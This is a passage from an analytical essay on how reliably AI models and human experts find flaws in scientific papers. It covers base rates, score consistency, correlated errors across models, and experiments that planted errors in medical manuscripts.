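Small error rates also add up over a long review. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. If each of the 27 had a 5% chance of contradicting the paper, independently of the others, the review would have about a 75% chance (1 − 0.95²⁷) of containing at least one such mistake.

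A long list of fair objections may itself produce a harsh verdict. Guo removed the scores from reviews by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 and had models rate each paper from the criticisms alone. The share of papers they rated acceptable was 35 points lower with Opus 5.5's criticisms than with Opus 4.6's. The gap was still 24 points after every criticism was rewritten in neutral language, so tone explains only part of it. Opus 5.5 may have found more serious problems, or the scorers may have treated 27 mostly minor criticisms as worse than 12, which would be another case of poor weighing.

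### If one paper in ten is flawed

Even a fairly good reviewer can be wrong about most of the papers it flags, because sound papers usually outnumber flawed ones. Suppose an editor has 1,000 papers, 100 of which have a serious flaw, and an AI reviewer flags 60% of the flawed papers and 20% of the sound ones. That makes 60 flawed papers and 180 sound ones, so only a quarter of the 240 flagged papers are flawed.

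In general, if π is the share of papers that are flawed, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged papers that are truly flawed is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

These are the results for some other assumed rates, with one paper in ten flawed throughout:

| Flawed papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Total flagged, of 1,000 | Share of flagged papers truly flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
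| 60% | 20% | 240 | 25% |
| 90% | 20% | 270 | 33% |
| 60% | 5% | 105 | 57% |
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 10% |

Cutting false alarms from 20% to 5% helps much more than raising detection from 60% to 90%. The last row shows a reviewer that sends back every paper, like Hamroun's harshest model. When it flags a paper, the chance that the paper is flawed is still one in ten, the same as before the review.

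An editor can also read the reasons for a flag. One who knows the field may dismiss a bad objection in a minute, and 180 false alarms would then be only a nuisance. An editor without that knowledge has to trust the flag or find a specialist.

### The same paper ten times

A model's verdict is also hard to trust if it changes when the model reviews the same paper again. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study, published in October 2026, in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. This produced nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for just over 30%. But the scores rarely varied much, and all ten stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

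Voss treats 56.5% as a failure at a reviewer's most basic task, but ten identical scores is a demanding standard. Suppose each paper's score varies between only two values. If all papers are equally inconsistent, GPT-6-Sol must give a paper its usual score about 94% of the time, since 0.944¹⁰ is about 0.56, and any two of its reviews of that paper would agree about 90% of the time. If instead 56.5% of papers always get the same score and the rest get either score with equal probability, two reviews would agree about 78% of the time. The real agreement rate is probably between the two.

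Steady scores aren't necessarily informative, either, since a program that gave every paper a 6 would be perfectly consistent. In Guo's study, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 submissions a 2. On papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected, its ratings separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. Its estimates of how the same papers ranked did better, at 0.66, so it had detected some differences that its ratings didn't reflect. *Beyond Imitation* describes a similar problem with AgentReview, an automated reviewing system whose scores varied little and were about the same for accepted and rejected papers.

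Two steady models can also contradict each other. Guo gave the same 24 submissions to successive versions of Claude Opus and Gemini, leaving out a few papers that a model recognised:

| Reviewer | Share of ratings on the accept side |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
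| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

When Guo reran Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, each changed its verdict on just one paper, yet one version accepted most of the papers and the other rejected most of them. Anthropic released the two versions only seven months apart, so it would be odd if their knowledge of machine learning differed that much. They differed mostly in how good a paper had to be for them to accept it, and they largely agreed about which papers were better. On 57 further submissions, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, while the shares they would accept differed by 44 percentage points.

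Criticisms can also stay the same while the score changes. A model might list the shuffled recordings and the misreported trial as flaws every time it reviews the Parkinson's study, but give it a 4 in some reviews and a 5 in others. Guo's experiment with the score-free reviews shows how much scores can differ when the criticisms are the same. When two versions of Opus rated papers from identical criticisms alone, the share Opus 5.5 put on the accept side was 17 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6's. When both could also see the papers, Opus 5.5's share was 14 points lower than Opus 4.6's.

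In assessing what a model can judge, whether its criticisms stay the same across runs matters more than whether its scores do. The evidence on criticisms is mixed. Repeated runs found many more errors on SPOT but none in Litvak's psychology papers.

### Asking a second model

An editor who doubts one model's flag might ask another model. In the example with 1,000 papers, suppose the second model also flags 60% of flawed papers and 20% of sound ones, and makes its mistakes independently. Then 36 of the 100 flawed papers and 36 of the 900 sound ones would get flags from both models, so half of the papers with two flags would be flawed. If the second model always made the same mistakes as the first, that share would stay at a quarter, as with one model.

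Real models are somewhere between these extremes. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, but the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people would. Mueller also tested six remedies, including choosing more varied models and discouraging conformity, but none both made the models' judgments independent and improved the panel's scores.

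Those errors are in overall scores. The gains from combining systems in Litvak's test suggest that models may overlap less in the particular flaws they notice. A second model can therefore be useful for finding flaws the first one missed, even if its agreement that a paper is bad adds little evidence.

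## How well do human experts find the same flaws?

The objection to AI reviewers depends on the assumption that an expert would see what a model misses. In the 1990s, medical editors tested how well their own reviewers found errors, using the same method as most of the AI benchmarks. They deliberately put errors into a manuscript, sent it to the reviewers and counted how many errors the reviewers reported.

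### Flawed papers sent to reviewers

In 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, and inserted eight errors. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and 221 replied. These reviewers found two errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The experiment mainly tested whether hiding the authors' names, or making reviewers sign their reports, would improve reviewing. Neither affected how many errors reviewers found.

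William Baxt and colleagues, also in 1998, wrote a fake paper describing a trial of propranolol, a heart drug, as a treatment for migraine, with 10 major errors and 13 minor ones. They sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and got 203 reviews back. The reviewers named about a third of the major errors on average. Whether a study's results support its conclusions is the central question in judging if its methods are sound, and 68% of the reviewers didn't notice that the results in this paper failed to do so.

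In the largest of these experiments, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee | 221 | 8 | 2.0 (25%) |
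| Baxt | 203 | 10 major | 3.4 (34%) |
| Schroter, first paper | 418 to 522 | 9 major | 2.6 (29%) |
| Schroter, second paper | 418 to 522 | 9 major | 2.7 (30%) |
| Schroter, third paper | 418 to 522 | 9 major | 3.0 (33%) |

Individual reviewers vary widely around the averages. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* notes that in an experiment with nine planted errors, nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none.

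Schroter's reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, where something other than chance influences who gets the treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Any course on clinical trials covers it, so the reviewers who missed it had probably been taught about it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to expect reviewers to detect most major errors, especially ones about the context of a study. This weakens the objection that AI reviewers lack domain expertise, because specialists should have their biggest advantage over outsiders in relating a study to earlier work.

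These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed, because someone who finds that a trial's randomisation was biased may reject the paper on that ground and not list its other flaws. But this can't be the whole explanation. In Baxt's experiment, the few reviewers who recommended acceptance had not found a fatal flaw that would let them stop early, yet they named only 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for those who recommended rejection.

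Journals also rarely rely on one reviewer. If each reviewer independently finds 30% of the errors, two will find 51% between them and three will find 66% (1 − 0.7³). The real figures would be lower, because reviewers tend to catch the same easy errors. Still, a model looks better against one reviewer than against a journal's usual panel.

### Training and checklists

Schroter's team had randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Both trained groups found more major errors than the untrained group soon afterwards, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to ASAPbio's summary of an earlier report on the trial. The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so the training may have made them stricter as well as more observant.

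Other attempts to improve peer review did little better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on review quality, though the results varied a lot between trials. A Cochrane review of ten studies found that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors, but that emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference.

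Making people work through the checklist has a much larger effect. COBPeer is an online tool that takes a reviewer through the items a report of a randomised trial should contain. Early-career researchers who used it caught 86% of the incompletely reported items, compared with 20% for the usual peer review of the same kind of paper. They also caught 61% of cases where a trial had switched its main outcome, compared with 11%. But they raised more false alarms, correctly passing 61% of the well-reported items, compared with 77% for usual peer review.

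These researchers probably found so many more flaws because they had to look at each item. They were junior, so seniority can't explain the difference. Models also found more when someone named the kind of flaw to look for. A missed flaw is therefore weak evidence of missing knowledge in people as well as models, particularly when the flaw is an omission.

### Does expertise help?

There is little evidence on how well human experts find the same flaws, even though the objection depends heavily on it. Most studies measure how highly editors rate a review, not how many known flaws it finds.

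Editors' ratings of reviewers are related to how many flaws those reviewers find, but not closely. Callaham, in a 1998 study in *JAMA*, collected editors' ratings of 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers and had 124 of those reviewers assess a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. The correlation between a reviewer's average rating and the number of flaws reported was 0.53, so ratings accounted for roughly 28% of the variation in flaws found. In King and Worthington's comparison, former editors preferred Claude's reviews to those of well-paid experts. That preference is therefore some evidence that Claude found more flaws, but not a substitute for counting them.

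Only about 20% of the variation in ratings came from who wrote the review, so the same expert evidently writes both good and poor reviews.

In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) surveyed 306 experienced reviewers at a specialty journal to find out what good reviewers have in common. The journal's editors had rated 2,856 reviews by this group over four years. Academic rank didn't predict better reviews, and neither did formal training in statistics or critical appraisal (assessing the quality of published studies). Working at a university hospital and being relatively young weakly predicted better reviews.

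*Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites other data in which a background in statistics or epidemiology did predict higher ratings. The two findings may not conflict, since taking a statistics course is different from working as a statistician. Both concern general knowledge of methods, so neither shows whether a cardiologist reviews a cardiology paper better than a neurologist would.

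Some journals use separate reviewers to check a paper's methods. From 1997, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* had one of two specialists in methodology and statistics read each original research article alongside the regular reviewers, according to *The use of dedicated methodology and statistical reviewers for peer review*. This suggests that the journal's editors were not confident that experts in the subject would catch the statistical problems.

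A direct test of domain expertise would give the same flawed papers to specialists in the topic and to equally experienced researchers from a neighbouring field, and compare what they find. The closest study compared how librarians and subject specialists assessed literature reviews. The librarians commented far more often on the search strategy, but nobody had planted flaws in those papers, so the study can't show who was right.

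These studies don't show that expertise is unimportant. Nearly all the reviewers had medical or scientific training, so comparing them can't show how a complete outsider would do. The planted errors were also mostly general, so the experiments hardly tested the flaws that only a specialist could recognise, where a specialist's advantage should be greatest.

### Two committees, the same papers

In the medical experiments, individual reviewers missed many of the flaws. In the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021, decisions depended heavily on which committee reviewed a paper. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

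Suppose there are 200 papers and each committee accepts 50, which is close to the usual rate at NeurIPS. If each rejects half of the other's choices, the results are:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 25 | 25 |
| First committee rejects | 25 | 125 |

The committees agree on 150 of the 200 papers, or 75%. A program that rejected every paper without reading it would also agree with either committee on 150 papers, so the agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish a second committee from such a program. The committees weren't choosing at random, though, since they accepted 25 of the same papers and random choices would overlap on only 12 or 13.

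Correlation is a better measure, because the program that rejects everything gets no credit for it. Here the correlation between the two committees is (0.125 − 0.25²)/(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.33. A model that predicted exactly how likely each paper is to be accepted by a randomly drawn committee would have a correlation of √0.33, about 0.58, with any one committee's decisions. No model could expect to do better without information about that particular committee, so a score of 0.5 on such a benchmark is close to the highest that can be expected.

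Even a model at the ceiling would only be predicting committees' decisions. Its score would fall if it rejected a paper for a fatal flaw that most committees overlook. Agreement seems to be a poor guide for human reviewers too. In Callaham's data, how often reviewers agreed with the editor's decision was poorly correlated with how many flaws they found in the fictitious manuscript. Benchmarks that match individual criticisms, such as PaperWeakness, have a similar problem, because human reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different points.

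The NeurIPS committees judged originality and importance as well as methods, and taste plays a larger part in those judgments. Many papers near the borderline could also reasonably have been accepted or rejected. The results therefore don't show that experts disagree this much about methods.

### Schroter's papers, reviewed by models

In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California released a preprint that gave the 2008 papers to language models. According to Geekweek's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, a Polish news report, the 15 models found between 53% and 96% of the planted errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. (The human figure is slightly below the averages for major errors in the original experiment, presumably because it includes the minor ones.)

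Papers that old, and discussion of their errors, could have been in the models' training data. The team therefore added a second set of papers, all randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Гоменюк (2026) describes this set in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a Russian news report. Opus 5.5 found up to 99% of the errors in the newer papers, so memory of the old ones is unlikely to explain its success. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged the reviews against a fixed answer key without being told which model had written each one.

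This is the most direct evidence in favour of the models, since humans and models reviewed the same papers with the same flaws. But the human score came from the 2008 experiment, while Opus 5.5 was scored by other models, which can be lenient judges. In Zhang and Abernethy's test, o3 scored 32 points higher when Gemini judged alone than when two judges had to agree. Even if lenient judging added 32 points here, Opus 5.5 would still have found 64% of the errors in the old papers, more than twice the human rate. The judges and Opus 5.5 also come from the same company, although judging against a fixed key leaves less room for favouritism than asking which review is better.

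A bigger limit is that the 14 types of error recur from paper to paper. They include biased allocation to groups and problems with ethical approval, which a reviewer can check in almost any trial. A high score is strong evidence that models can apply general method knowledge to medical papers, but it doesn't show that they know what specialists in a particular disease accept as normal practice. A detection rate also doesn't count false alarms.

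### A fair comparison

A fair comparison between people and models requires the same instructions as well as the same papers and flaws. Geekweek reports that the reviewers in 2008 didn't know that anyone had planted errors. A model asked to list methodological errors has an easier task than a reviewer who has to advise a journal on whether to publish. Researchers could give both the *BMJ*'s ordinary request for a review, then ask both to search for errors and see how much each improves.

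The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per manuscript, while reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial took just under two hours on average, whether or not they had been trained. If the same reviewers found most of the errors when paid to spend a full day, their low scores would reflect limited effort rather than limited knowledge. The rapidPeer reviewers were paid and required to read the whole paper, but nobody knows how many planted errors they would have caught.

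Researchers could give the same articles to specialists in each field and to scientists from outside it, with two hours per paper and the instructions that the models received. The same judges should score the human and AI reviews together, without knowing which is which. Some of the papers should have no planted flaws, so that the judges can count false alarms in both sets of reviews. To test domain expertise, the flaws would have to include some that specialists wrote and outsiders would probably miss. Hamroun's field-specific flaws would be a reasonable place to start.
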